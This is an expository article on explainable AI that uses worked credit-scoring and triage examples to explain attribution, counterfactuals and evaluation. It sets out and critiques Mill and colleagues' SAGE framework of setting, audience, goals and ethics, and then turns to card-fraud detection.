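# Explainable AI in context: tailoring explanations to the user, the situation and the domain, and the SAGE framework

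## What it means to tailor an explanation, and how to tell whether it helped

Explainable AI (XAI) is the field that develops methods for showing people how or why an AI system produced its outputs. Most of these systems are machine-learning models, which learn from past cases to turn inputs, such as the details on a loan form, into an output, such as a credit score. Even specialists often cannot follow how a complex model reaches its result, so researchers have developed many kinds of explanation. These include lists of the inputs that most affected the result, similar past cases, simple rules that imitate the model, and statements of what would have changed the result.

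An explanation that helps a programmer may be useless to a customer. Tailoring means changing an explanation's content, amount, form, timing or delivery to suit a reader, task or situation. Personalisation is tailoring to one individual. The explanation context is the set of facts that determine which explanation is suitable, and Mill and colleagues' SAGE framework divides it into setting, audience, goals and ethics. This sense of "context" is unrelated to in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in a prompt.

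### One refusal, four readers

Suppose a bank rejects a loan application because its model gave the application too low a score. The applicant wants to know what counted against the application and what would change the decision. The loan officer who has to sign the refusal wants to know whether the model's recommendation is sound in this case. An auditor wants to know how the model treats applicants in general and whether that treatment is lawful. The developer wants to find where the model is unreliable and fix it.

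Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019) worked through much the same case in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, an IBM Research paper that introduced an open-source toolkit. They gave the loan officer past applicants who resembled the present one. The applicant got an explanation based on a few features of their own profile. A bank executive, who much like the auditor is interested in the model's overall behaviour, got a simpler model that imitates the real one. A later paper on the toolkit, *AI Explainability 360* (2021), describes a web demo that offers a data scientist, a loan officer and a bank customer different methods of explaining the same credit decisions.

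Without such matching, problems arise when one group hands its work to another. Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, describe engineers who deliver a ranked list of influential variables and believe they have given a transparent rationale. The decision-makers who receive it want to know how the prediction would change if they took some feasible action, and whether they can trust the data.

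### Attribution and counterfactuals, worked through

Feature attribution gives each input a number for its contribution to one output. Here is an invented credit model, simple enough to work by hand:

score = 20 + income in £ thousands − 5 × missed payments + 2 × years in current job

The bank lends to applicants who score 60 or above. Our applicant earns £30,000, has missed three payments and has been in the same job for five years, so their score is 20 + 30 − 15 + 10 = 45.

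*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP. SHAP starts from a base value, the model's average output, and divides the difference between that average and this applicant's score among the inputs. For a linear model with independent inputs, each input's contribution is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average value.

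| Input | Weight | This applicant | Average applicant | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (£ thousands) | 1 | 30 | 38 | −8 |
| Missed payments | −5 | 3 | 1 | −10 |
| Years in job | 2 | 5 | 6 | −2 |

The average applicant scores 65. The contributions add up to −20, and 65 − 20 = 45.

Few models in use are this simple. For a non-linear one, SHAP in effect reveals the inputs one at a time, records how far the expected output moves at each step, and averages over every possible order. A year earlier, *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) had proposed LIME, which makes many altered copies of the case, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to the copies that most resemble the original. That linear model's coefficients are the explanation. LIME also has a setting for the maximum number of inputs to show. Ribeiro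 and colleagues noted that it could be as large as the user can handle, but they kept it constant and left the idea to future work.

These numbers are less objective than they look, because they depend on whom we compare the applicant with. Suppose we use the average successful applicant, who earns £48,000, has 0.4 missed payments and six years in the job, and scores 78. The contributions become −18 for income, −13 for missed payments and −2 for years in the job. Income now outranks missed payments, though neither the model nor the applicant has changed. Every attribution method involves choices of this kind, according to Sarpong and Commey (2026) in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. Their survey cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Two readers may therefore get different rankings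 because their tools had different settings, even though nobody tailored the explanations. Sarpong and Commey also warn against reading attributions as causes, because most methods measure association relative to a reference and do not show what would happen if someone intervened to change an input.

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to differ for the output to change. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving such explanations to people affected by automated decisions. In their example, an applicant is refused a loan because of an income of £30,000 and would have got it with £45,000. In our invented model, the applicant is 15 points short and each extra thousand pounds of income adds a point, so an extra £15,000 would also have secured the loan. A clean payment record would have added 15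 points too, so whoever writes the explanation must choose which of the two changes to tell the applicant about.

Wachter and colleagues give three aims for such explanations: to understand the decision, to contest it, and to learn what to change next time. Which counterfactual is more useful depends on the applicant's aim. The second counterfactual is poor advice, because nobody can undo a missed payment. But if the payment record is wrong, it is what the applicant needs to contest the decision. The auditor would learn very little from either.

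That is because both are local explanations, which concern one output, while the auditor needs a global one, which describes the behaviour of the whole model. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, suggest that global explanations suit scientific understanding and detecting bias, and local ones suit justifying a particular decision. Neither can replace the other, because an input that matters a lot across the whole model may not matter near one case, and vice versa. In our example the formula is itself the global explanation, but a real bank's model would be too long to write on one line.

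### Changing the wording and changing the facts

A designer can vary the content of an explanation (an attribution or a counterfactual), the amount (two inputs or twenty), the form (a sentence or a chart), the timing (with the decision or only on request) and the delivery (a letter, a screen, a conversation). The designer can fit any of these to the reader's role, knowledge or personality, to the task, to circumstances such as noise or hurry, or to the domain, with its own vocabulary and consequences of error. Doshi-Velez and Kim single out time and expertise. A clinician making a decision at a hospital bedside needs an explanation they can take in quickly, while a scientist may be willing to spend hours on one, and domain experts may prefer a larger and more sophisticated explanation. They offer these as hypotheses for experiments to test.

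With this much freedom, an explanation can come to suit its reader so well that it no longer describes the model. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, a paper from October 2026 whose title abbreviates "General Framework for Generating Explanations", gives a formulation that helps to keep the two things apart. It starts from a question *q*, an audience *u* and a context *c*, which here means the permitted changes and the assumptions about the domain. The system first extracts evidence *E* from the data, the model and its outputs, and if necessary from an extra analysis such as SHAP. Each claim in *E* carries a record of its source, the operation that produced it, its assumptions and its limitations. Only then comes the step that produces the explanation *e*:

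*e* = *A*(*E*, *q*, *u*)

*A* selects, orders and words the claims. The audience first matters at this step, since "evidence extraction is held fixed", in Zhong's phrase, for a given question and context. *A* may not add claims of its own. If a language model does the wording and adds a new proposition, that proposition must go back for evidence before it is communicated.

Suppose an accountant and a first-time borrower apply with identical figures and ask the same question. Both have the same *E*. The accountant might get the table above, while the borrower might get a sentence explaining that missed payments and a below-average income counted most against the application. These explanations differ in their wording and in the details they include. Telling the borrower that "the bank thinks you are careless with money" would add a new claim that nothing in the record supports.

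By contrast, an auditor who asks how the model treats applicants in general has changed the question, *q*, so the system must extract new evidence. Much of what is called tailoring to a role is really just answering the different questions that different people ask.

The rule against new claims protects an explanation's soundness (how truthfully it describes the model) but not its completeness (how much of the model it describes). Someone could leave the missed payments out of the letter to spare the borrower's feelings, and every remaining sentence would still be true. Zhong also states that the framework is conceptual. The paper tests it by classifying existing explanation methods, without a user study, so it cannot show whether readers are better off.

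### What counts as helping

An explanation can succeed on one measure and fail on another. Satisfaction is whether people like the explanation. Perceived understanding is how well they say they understand the system, and actual understanding is how well they answer questions about it or predict what it will do. Trust is their willingness to depend on the system, and more trust is not always better. If the bank's model is right about 80 applications in 100, a loan officer who trusts it completely also gets 80 right, which is no improvement on the model alone. The officer should have appropriate reliance, which means accepting the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Task performance is the quality and speed of the work, such as how many wrong decisions the officer catches.

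Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) tested explanations of credit decisions in *Credit where credit is due*, a research note from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority. They recruited 8,860 adults online and randomly assigned each to one of four types of explanation. Everyone judged the same five hypothetical credit decisions, accepting or challenging each, and earned money for correct answers. Participants who received more information about how the algorithm worked felt more confident in their ability to judge its decisions, but on average judged them worse.

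The most effective type overall, a plain overview of the data available to the algorithm, helped people challenge flaws in the decision logic but made them worse at noticing incorrect input data. Belton and colleagues suggest that extra information may make an error harder to spot, or may lead people to check whether the algorithm followed its rule instead of whether the rule was sensible. A lender that chose its explanation by asking customers how confident they felt would have chosen a poor one. The experiment assigned explanations at random, so it compares them with one another but does not test whether different people need different ones.

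It also matters who takes part in a test and what they do. Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish three levels of evaluation:

- **Functionally grounded** evaluation involves no people. Researchers compute some property of the explanation, such as how few inputs it uses or how closely it tracks the model.
- **Human-grounded** evaluation uses real people, often laypeople, on simplified tasks. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an explanation and an input (forward simulation), or say what would have to change for the output to change.
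- **Application-grounded** evaluation puts the explanation in front of the people who do the job, while they do it or a close version of it. A useful baseline is how much an explanation from another human helps.

Methods further down this list cost more but provide more valuable evidence. When an explanation is tailored to novices, a computed measure can show that it has shorter sentences, but not that novices understand it. Doshi-Velez and Kim think such proxies are most appropriate once experiments with people have validated them. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2023) are more sceptical about the middle level too. They cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which neither people's success at forward simulation nor their ratings of the explanations predicted how well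 the explanations helped with a real task.

### The matching test

Even a good outcome measure, with the right people, can leave the main question open. Suppose novices get a short text, experts get a detailed chart, and both groups do better than they did with no explanation. The short text might simply be good for everybody. To find out, each kind of user has to receive both the explanation meant for them and the one meant for others, which is what "matching test" means here. With invented comprehension scores out of ten, the results might look like this:

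| | Short text | Detailed chart |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 7 | 5 |
| Experts | 6 | 8 |

Suppose novices score 7 with a short text and 5 with a chart, while experts score 6 with the text and 8 with the chart. With equal numbers of novices and experts, tailoring gives an average of 7.5, one point more than giving everyone the text or everyone the chart. If the experts' scores were reversed, both groups would do best with the text, so giving it to everyone would average 7.5 and tailoring would add nothing. A study that tested only the text on novices and the chart on experts could not show whether tailoring helped, because it would not measure how each group does with the other explanation.

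The best version also has to change from one group to the other. If experts scored 7.5 with the short text and 7 with the chart, the chart would hurt novices more than experts, but the short text would still be best for both.

The gain from tailoring also depends on the mix of novices and experts and on how reliably the system can tell them apart. If nine in ten users are novices, the scores in the table average 6.9 when everyone gets the short text and 7.1 with perfect tailoring. Each user who gets the wrong version loses two points, so a system that misclassifies more than one in ten users, whether novices or experts, does worse than one that gives everyone the short text.

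The versions must also differ in a way that matters to readers, which a designer's intention does not guarantee. *Mind the Prompt* (2026) reports a survey in which people tried to identify the kind of reader each of 72 generated explanations was meant for. They chose the intended profile 49.8% of the time in a construction case and 62.4% in an agricultural one.

Researchers can test matching with individuals as well as groups. In *Learning from How Users Interpret* (2026), Munduku and Negre had 122 people write freely about four everyday offers, such as a phone plan and a meal-kit service. Software built a profile of each person from the kinds of information they emphasised, such as price, access and availability. They then read recommendations for a film, an exhibition, a cooking workshop and a concert, each with an explanation made up of six fixed sentences. Only the order of the sentences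 varied. Each participant saw one explanation ordered to fit their own profile, one ordered to fit another participant's, one ordered by the average of everyone else's profiles, and one ordered by a language model using their profile and the situation.

After the explanation disappeared, participants answered two factual or practical questions about it. They got 86.5% right with their own order, 66.0% with another person's, 63.9% with the average order and 73.0% with the language model's. Each participant's profile also served exactly once as another person's, so those two conditions used the same set of orders, and the difference between them has to come from the match between order and reader.

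Perceived understanding was also higher when the order was their own: 63.1% agreed that they had understood the information, compared with 32.8% when the order was another person's. Acceptance of the recommendation did not differ reliably. Munduku and Negre therefore found that actual understanding improved without a detectable increase in persuasion, as one would hope from an explanation.

One reason for caution is that participants answered the questions after the text had disappeared, so the questions measured short-term memory as well as comprehension. The participants were volunteers from lecture halls, social media and a doctoral students' group, and the study did not compare the profiles with simply asking people what they care about. Twenty percentage points is also a large effect for changing the order of six sentences, and the result needs repeating with other people and with more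 important decisions than how to spend an evening out.

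## The SAGE framework: setting, audience, goals and ethics

Researchers in XAI widely agree that an explanation has to suit its context, but few of them have said what context consists of. Mill, Garn, Ryman-Tubb and Turner (2024) proposed SAGE to fill that gap. (Unrelated methods share the name, including one that measures how much each input contributes to a model's overall performance.)

SAGE had a practical motive. Mill and colleagues cite a 2022 report by the Carnegie UK Trust and the Data Justice Lab, which found 61 automated decision systems that public bodies had cancelled, including tools for identifying children at risk and detecting fraudulent welfare claims. Concerns about transparency played a significant part in the cancellations. Mill and colleagues also cite a 2017 survey by Miller, Howe and Sonenberg, which gave evidence that researchers were building explanations for themselves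 instead of for the people who would use them. Telling these researchers to consider context would not help much, because authors used the word to mean different things: the event that makes an explanation necessary, the reader's existing beliefs, the purpose of explaining, or the law. Explainability itself also lacked an overarching definition, which is the starting point of *explanatory pragmatism*, a framework for medical AI.

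Mill and colleagues began with thirteen core papers on the design or evaluation of XAI, from leading computer science journals and conferences. They noted common themes, searched Google Scholar for related keywords and followed up citations. Then they coded the material, sorting it under labels that they revised as they went, and arrived at four themes. This method can show that XAI researchers keep raising these themes, but not that attending to them produces better explanations, and it would tend to miss anything the whole field neglects.

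### Two views of context

Mill and colleagues based their idea of context on an older debate about devices that respond to their surroundings. Designers of such devices had defined context as, for example, the user's location and the people and objects nearby. Dourish, in *What We Talk About When We Talk About Context* (2004), found four assumptions behind definitions like this: context is information, so a system can store it; designers can decide in advance what counts as context for their application; what counts does not change from one occasion to the next; and context is separate from the activity within it.

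Dourish rejected all four. He argued that something is context only in relation to an activity, and that what is relevant changes as the activity goes on. Suppose two people are discussing a book. Their location is background until one of them says the place is too public and they should move, and then it becomes the topic. Nobody could have determined beforehand whether location mattered to this conversation.

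The difference affects how one would build an explanation system. On the stored-information view, a hospital's system might hold a profile of a nurse (no training in statistics, ten seconds to spare) and choose an explanation to match. On the interactional view, the nurse might ask why one patient ranks above another, and the question makes the other patient relevant, even though no profile mentioned that patient.

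Mill and colleagues see a place for both views. Treating context as stored information suits a system whose rules seldom change, while the interactional view applies when an explanation becomes a dialogue and the system adapts to the reader's changing understanding. They think most XAI still takes the first approach. Dourish, however, considered the two views incompatible because he thought a system could not model context as stored information.

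The best-known definition of context in that older field comes from Dey (2001), in *Understanding and Using Context*: "any information that can be used to characterise the situation of an entity". The entity can be the user, the application, or any other person, place or thing that matters to how the two interact. Dey found some earlier definitions too narrow because they only listed examples, and others too vague because they offered synonyms such as "aspects of the current situation".

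Mill and colleagues object that this definition takes the developer's point of view and treats context as settled in advance. The objection is only partly convincing, because the definition explicitly covers the user and doesn't require the information to stay the same. Their own definition is "any information needed by the explanation system" to satisfy the audience's explanation goals, usability requirements and ethical expectations. It adds that the audience's needs determine what counts as context, so the context changes when those needs do. But it still assumes that context is information, the first of the assumptions that Dourish rejected. In practice, SAGE mostly treats context as stored information, with a reminder to keep it up to date.

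### Audience

SAGE defines the audience as "the immediate recipients of the system-delivered explanation". The word "immediate" limits the audience to people who deal with the explanation system directly. Mill and colleagues use the term "stakeholders" for people who are affected by the explanation but have no direct contact with the system.

Many authors have sorted these people into roles. Tomsett and colleagues (2018) listed six: the creator of the system, the operator who gives it inputs and receives its outputs, the executor who makes decisions using those outputs, the person a decision is about, the person whose data the system uses, and the examiner who investigates it. Only the creator and the operator interact with the system directly. Meske and colleagues (2022) instead distinguished users, developers, managers, regulators and affected individuals. Others sort people by technical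 skill, such as novices, data experts and AI experts. Mill and colleagues prefer roles, which makes sense because a nurse and a hospital manager may know equally little about machine learning and still need quite different explanations.

A list of roles saves work only if people in the same role have similar needs and those needs stay stable over time. Mill and colleagues think this is most plausible in regulated industries, where rules often assign different duties to different people.

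The audience part of SAGE also covers people's mental models, which are their own pictures of how something works. A new explanation has to fit into a person's mental model or change it. When Wang and colleagues (2020) designed explanations together with clinicians, they found that access to the raw data was important because it let the clinicians reconcile the system's explanations with their own knowledge. Chromik and colleagues (2021) asked people without technical training to work out how a whole model behaved from a handful of explanations of single outputs. Participants' perceived understanding fell once they had a chance to examine their own answers. A designer who assesses the audience by asking people whether they understand the system may therefore overestimate how well they do.

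Mill and colleagues favour dialogue because mental models change, and in a dialogue the audience can keep asking questions until it understands. They want the dialogue to run both ways, since an expert often knows things that the data leave out. For example, a nurse may have seen a patient run in from the car park, which would explain a fast pulse. They call this exchange a "learning loop", in which the system improves as well as the person. The system therefore needs a way to use what the expert tells it, as well as a good explanation screen.

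### Setting

The setting consists of "factors affecting the usability and comprehension of the explanation", including how often people need one. Many authors hold that people want explanations only when something unexpected happens, such as a refused loan or a mechanical fault, but a film recommender may have to explain every suggestion. Sometimes an explanation isn't worth the effort of producing or reading it. Mill and colleagues cite Edwards and Veale's argument that a person who just wants something done, such as the removal of a search result, may not need one. The setting also includes when people need explanations. Traffic controllers need them while they work, whereas an auditor can wait.

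The setting also determines the balance between soundness and completeness. Mill and colleagues take these terms from *Too much, too little, or just right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013). For the invented credit model in the previous section, "missed payments lower your score" is sound but far from complete. A letter that mentioned all three inputs but misstated the points for each year in the job as five instead of two would be more complete but less sound.

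Kulesza and colleagues studied a music recommender. Mill and colleagues report that people in the study wanted explanations that were both sound and complete, and preferred completeness when they had to choose. Kulesza and colleagues themselves concluded that completeness mattered more than soundness for the accuracy of people's mental models. They also found that adding certain types of information improved those models and gave people a better view of the trade-off between the effort of attending to the explanations and the benefit. In this case people preferred what helped them, but designers cannot count on that.

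Mill and colleagues do not extend the result to medicine. A bad song recommendation does no harm, but an approximate account of a diagnosis could be dangerous, so they want explanations in high-stakes settings to match the model almost perfectly. They conclude that designers there should favour models that are explainable by design over complex models with an explanation added afterwards, because the added explanation is a simplified estimate. This removes the approximation but doesn't make the explanation short, since a transparent formula can still have thirty inputs.

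SAGE also includes the limits of comprehension under setting, so an explanation's length matters. Mill and colleagues cite the view that people can hold only six or seven items in working memory, and fewer when they are processing something else at the same time. Most researchers therefore measure an explanation's comprehensibility by its size, such as the number of causes it mentions, but this is only a functionally grounded measure. Gilpin and colleagues (2018) warned that a simplified explanation can lead people to dangerous conclusions, and suggested letting readers choose between a simpler account and a more accurate one.

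### Goals

In SAGE, the goal of an explanation is to answer a specific audience's questions, which researchers have sorted in many ways. Haynes, Cohen and Ritter (2009) distinguished questions about what something is, how it works and how to use it. Work on expert systems in the 1980s had already separated how a program reached a conclusion from why the conclusion was justified. The goal can also be one of the aims that Wachter and colleagues gave for counterfactuals, such as contesting a decision. Mill and colleagues doubt that anyone could list every possible question, and they want the designer to identify the audience's main ones.

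Whether an explanation is complete or only partial depends on who receives it. Mill and colleagues give the example of a burglary, explained by saying that the burglar got over the wall, broke the kitchen window and climbed in. This may satisfy a layperson, but a crime scene investigator will want to know which wall it was, how the burglar got over it and what tool broke the window.

Mill and colleagues follow Hilary Putnam in judging an explanation by its relevance to the audience's interests. They call an explanation full if it gives this audience enough detail to satisfy its curiosity. Otherwise it is partial and calls for more dialogue. Some philosophers reserve "full explanation" for an ideal as strict as a mathematical proof, but Mill and colleagues agree with those who think nobody could give an explanation that left no room for further questions.

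Fullness in this sense depends on whether the reader has any questions left, while completeness depends on how much of the model the explanation describes. A table of all thirty inputs could be nearly complete and still be only a partial explanation for a nurse who wants to know what to check first.

People can stop asking questions because they have been misled, so under this definition a smooth but wrong account is a full explanation if it satisfies the reader. Mill and colleagues can reply that SAGE deals with truthfulness separately, under ethics. But a true explanation can also leave people wrongly confident, as the extra information did in Belton and colleagues' credit experiment.

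Mill and colleagues consider a more demanding test, by Sanneman and Shah (2020), which checks whether people know the system's inputs and outputs, understand the model, and can say what would have to change to alter the output. They object that someone could pass all three parts without getting the information they wanted. That is true, but someone could also get that information and fail all three parts, so a designer who wants to know whether an explanation works should test both what people understand and whether they got the information they wanted.

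### Ethics

The ethics part covers truthfulness, fairness and sustainability. Mill and colleagues give several reasons not to assume that explanations are truthful. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) showed that explanations can mislead people about bias. A model can infer a person's race or gender from correlated facts such as a zip code without its explanation revealing this. Explanations can also mislead without anyone intending it. Zhang, Song and Sun (2019) tested LIME on three datasets and found that the importance it assigned to inputs was inconsistent when they changed its sampling settings.

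They propose transparency as the remedy, meaning that the system should convey the reasoning relevant to the audience's goal rather than describe everything. It can also state the conditions under which its output or explanation stops being reliable.

Mill and colleagues sum up the ethics part as "I trust it", and they expect trust to make people more willing to adopt AI. Trust is a risky aim, because an accurate explanation of a bad model should make people trust it less. The advice about stating limits is better, because it supports appropriate reliance by helping people judge when to reject the system's output as well as when to accept it.

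Mill and colleagues include sustainability because they think the field has largely ignored it. Some systems use language models to put explanations into words, and they cite a 2019 estimate that a single training run of one such model, BERT, had roughly the carbon footprint of a trans-American flight. They found little research on the footprint of XAI itself. Sustainability also fits awkwardly with their definition of context, which refers to the ethical expectations *of the audience*, since a triage nurse, for example, may have no expectations about how much energy an alert uses.

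### A specification for a triage alert

Suppose a hospital has a model that reads the vital signs and test results of people waiting in its emergency department, and raises an alert when someone is likely to get seriously worse within six hours. The example is invented. Two groups receive explanations from the system: the triage nurse who sees each alert, and a patient-safety team that reviews the alerts every month. A SAGE specification for each might look like this:

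| | Triage nurse | Patient-safety team |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | Experienced, can see the patient, no training in statistics | Two doctors and a data analyst, none of whom saw the patients |
| Setting | Needed at each alert; ten seconds, on a shared screen in a noisy room; two reasons at most | Needed once a month; an afternoon in an office; tables and charts |
| Goals | Should this patient be seen sooner? What should I check first? | Which patients does the model miss? How many alerts are false? |
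| Ethics | Say which data are missing; keep private details off the shared screen | Compare errors between groups of patients; say where the numbers are too small to judge |

The nurse might then read: "High risk of getting worse within six hours. Breathing rate up from 18 to 26 in the past hour. Blood pressure falling. No blood results yet." This suggests measuring the breathing rate again and following up on the blood test. It would not help the safety team, who need the model's record over hundreds of patients. Like the auditor in the loan example, they need different evidence as well as different wording.

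The two columns describe the same model in the same hospital. A designer who knew only that the setting was "a busy emergency department" could not tell how long the explanation could be, because that depends on who reads it and when. Mill and colleagues therefore put the audience at the centre of the framework. They hold that the audience decides whether an explanation is good, and that its perspective determines what belongs under setting, goals and ethics.

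### How well the framework holds up

The definition of context excludes very little. To answer the nurse's question, the explanation system needs the information that the breathing rate raised the patient's risk. Read literally, the definition therefore makes the reasons for the model's output part of the context, along with the noise in the room. Zhong's formulation in the previous section is more precise on this point because it separates the evidence about the model from the audience and the question.

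The boundaries between the four parts are also unclear. SAGE puts comprehension under setting, but how much a nurse can understand is a fact about the nurse, so two designers might record it in different places. This placement also creates a more serious inconsistency. Mill and colleagues describe the factors in the setting as fixed in advance and unchangeable, and they include the limits of the audience's mental model among them, but in discussing the audience they say that mental models change constantly. For example, a nurse who has seen two hundred alerts can take in more than a nurse who has seen only two.

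Patients have the most at stake, but they are missing from the specification because they don't receive the explanation. In SAGE's terms, they are stakeholders but not part of the audience. The ethics part gives the designer some reason to consider them, since it includes fairness and wider social concerns, but nothing in the framework prompts anyone to ask what patients would want to know. If the hospital decided to show patients their own alerts, they would become an audience and get a separate column. SAGE does not help the hospital decide whether to do this.

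The parts can also conflict, and SAGE has no procedure for settling conflicts. Suppose the average patient's risk is 8% and this patient's is 35%, and that feature attribution divides the difference of 27 percentage points as follows:

| Input | Contribution (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Breathing rate | +11 |
| Blood pressure | +7 |
| Age | +4 |
| Number of earlier hospital visits | +3 |
| The other 26 inputs together | +2 |

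Two reasons account for 18 of the 27 points, or two-thirds. Four would account for 25, or 93%, but the nurse has time for only two. The fourth reason, the number of earlier visits, matters most for fairness. People may have few earlier visits because they are healthy or because they find it hard to get care, and in the second case the model may underestimate their risk. There is therefore an ethical reason to show this input, even though the setting is a reason to leave it out. A button could reveal more reasons when the nurse has time, but the designer still has to choose what appears first, and two designers who both filled in the table correctly could make opposite choices.

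Mill and colleagues present SAGE as a guide to help people building an explanation system for a particular application collect and organise what the audience needs. That purpose answers some of the objections above. A checklist can be broad, and recording a fact under the wrong heading does little harm as long as it is recorded. The missing patient and the unsettled conflicts are more serious, because a designer could complete the whole checklist without noticing that the patient is missing or knowing what to do about the conflicts.

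Mill and colleagues did not test in their 2024 paper whether SAGE leads to better designs. They left validation in a working environment to later work, and Mill, Garn and Turner (2024) have since applied the framework to card fraud in *Real-World Efficacy of Explainable Artificial Intelligence using the SAGE Framework*. A direct test would give several teams the same model and the same users, have half of the teams use SAGE, and compare how well the users understood the system and made decisions. Mill and colleagues also warn that the framework depends on information from industry partners, who are hard to find. Without a partner, designers may have to make assumptions about the audience and write them down.

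### Two later proposals

Others, including the UK's data protection regulator, have also described what an explanation should be tailored to. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) organises the design of an explanation around three questions: who needs it, what needs explaining, and how to deliver it. It distinguishes developers, operators such as doctors and bankers, validators such as auditors, and subjects such as patients and customers. It includes subjects even if they never interact with the model, which is a clear improvement on SAGE's definition of the audience.

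They also give more guidance than Mill and colleagues on choosing a method. Under "what", they compare methods by whether they explain one output or the whole model, whether they describe its behaviour or its inner mechanism, and how much model access, time and computing power they need. Under "how", they consider numbers, pictures, text and interactive tools. They then suggest which methods and formats suit each group, as starting points rather than firm recommendations.

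Dhar and colleagues consider a hypothetical hospital model that predicts whether patients with chronic heart failure will be readmitted within 30 days. They choose a ranked bar chart of SHAP values for the clinician. In their own table, however, they list SHAP's family of methods as best suited to developers and validators, and suggest counterfactuals for operators such as clinicians. They also say that the hospital can run only methods that need little computing power, although they class one common version of SHAP as slow. The choice may still be defensible, since other versions are faster and the chart is meant to make the numbers accessible, but the example shows how much judgement the three questions leave to the designer. The patient gets little more attention than in SAGE, because Dhar and colleagues warn that focusing on the clinician may shut the patient out but still design the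 explanation for the clinician.

Patel's doctoral thesis at the University of Ottawa, *Attention to Context Is What xAI Needs* (2026), gives more detail about procedure. Patel divides context into the situation and the person receiving the explanation, and considers the time and place of each. To show that the situation matters, Patel borrows an example from the philosopher Germund Hesslow. Every fire needs oxygen, but we explain a house fire by a lit match, and mention oxygen only when a fire breaks out in a container that normally has none.

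Patel's process has six tasks. Developers identify and recruit the people who need explanations, ask them what they want to know, turn the answers into requirements, and look for existing methods that might meet them. They then test the resulting explanations on the same people and, if the explanations fail, write requirements for a new or modified method. When requirements conflict, Patel recommends standard engineering tools such as decision matrices, ranked votes and group decision rules ranging from unanimity to dictatorship. The hospital could use these tools to decide about the fourth reason on the nurse's screen, but they don't determine whose needs should count most. Nurses and engineers could still ignore the patients' needs when they vote.

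Patel tried the process on a series of crashes in which Tesla cars running the Autopilot driver-assistance system hit stationary emergency vehicles. The 26 interviewees included pedestrians, drivers, lawyers, first responders and AI developers. They wanted to know, for example, why the system had failed to distinguish flashing emergency lights from red traffic lights, and why it had switched itself off less than a second before a crash instead of braking. Patel turned such questions into requirements and looked for existing methods that met them, but the fit was often poor. Several methods can highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the system, such as a row of lights, but they don't show what distinguished those lights from others, which is what the interviewees wanted to know.

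This part of the process produced a list of questions that a designer could use, with the gaps in current methods marked. The rest is untested. Patel had no access to Tesla's models and so could not produce real explanations, which ruled out the last two tasks. Patel also classified the interviews without a second analyst to check the results, no developer used the framework independently, and no interviewee judged an explanation produced with it. Patel's basic test for the fifth task is to ask the recipient, "Is this explanation adequate?" This test has the same weakness as SAGE's definition of a full explanation, because people can answer yes without having understood the system.

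## Card fraud: SAGE applied, and explanations tested on professional analysts

Mill and colleagues chose card fraud for their own application of SAGE. The domain is good for testing whether explanations help, because analysts repeat the same task all day and the business can estimate what each mistake costs.

### The analyst's task

When a customer pays by card online, the shop asks the card's issuer for permission and usually gets an answer within two seconds. In that time, software has to judge whether the payment is genuine. Mill, Garn and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities in Real Time Fraud Detection*, describe how the software combines many signals into a risk score. These include how easily a thief could resell the goods, whether the customer has ordered before, whether the customer's device is near the delivery address, and whether the purchase is out of character, such as an 80-year-old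 suddenly buying five flat-screen televisions.

For a long time, fraud-detection software mostly checked payments against a list of fixed rules that fraud experts could read and change. New European and UK requirements for checking customers' identity then increased the data a shop passes to the card issuer from fewer than ten variables per payment to more than a hundred. Mill and colleagues argue that hand-written rules can't handle so many variables, or keep up with thieves who keep changing their methods. They expect machine learning to do most of the analysis, so analysts will need explanations that they didn't need before.

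Fraud is rare. Mill and colleagues cite a Visa executive who put it at 0.1% of the company's transactions. *Explainability Solution Space* (Mestre, Albert and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical detector at a European retail bank that handles about 4.2 million payments a day, of which about 3,400 (0.08%) are fraudulent. The detector catches 83% of the frauds, and 71% of its alarms are correct, so each day it catches roughly 2,800 frauds, misses 600 and stops 1,100 genuine payments.

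Both kinds of mistake cost money, but in different amounts. If the shop turns away a genuine customer, it loses the sale and perhaps the customer, who may be embarrassed or unable to buy groceries. If it accepts a stolen card, it loses the goods and has to return the money. *SAGE* (2026), a paper about an unrelated fraud detector with the same name as the framework, lists these unequal costs among the main difficulties of detecting fraud, along with a strict limit on false alarms and fraudsters who adapt.

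Human analysts usually review only the uncertain cases. At the online retailer that Amarasinghe and colleagues studied, a model scores each order from 0 to 1,000. The software approves orders below 500 and declines those above 617, and analysts review the ones in between, plus a few that special rules select. About 15% of the orders under review are fraudulent. That is a far higher rate than in card payments generally, but most of the orders analysts review are still legitimate.

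*Aiding Humans in Financial Fraud Decision Making* (2024) reports that investigators have to piece together information by hand from sources that include AI alerts, transaction histories, social media and the law. It criticises existing visual tools because they support only isolated parts of this work, such as explaining an alert, and so add another layer of information. An explanation therefore has to save investigators more effort than it takes to read.

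### A scenario, and an explanation built to fit it

Research on fraud detection had paid little attention to these conditions. In their 2023 paper, Mill and colleagues reviewed 56 articles on detecting card fraud and checked whether they addressed four practical problems: false alarms, the rarity of fraud, changing criminal methods, and the need for real-time answers. Only two articles addressed all four, and five addressed none. Mill and colleagues also found just one article from the previous 21 years specifically about explainable AI for card fraud.

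They used scenario-based design to bring these conditions into the design of an explanation. This method starts with a story about a particular person doing a particular job, and uses it to work out what a system would have to do. Cirqueira, Nedbal and colleagues (2020), in *Scenario-Based Requirements Elicitation for User-Centric Explainable AI*, had already developed scenarios with experts in banking fraud to identify what reviewers need from an explanation before they start working with a model.

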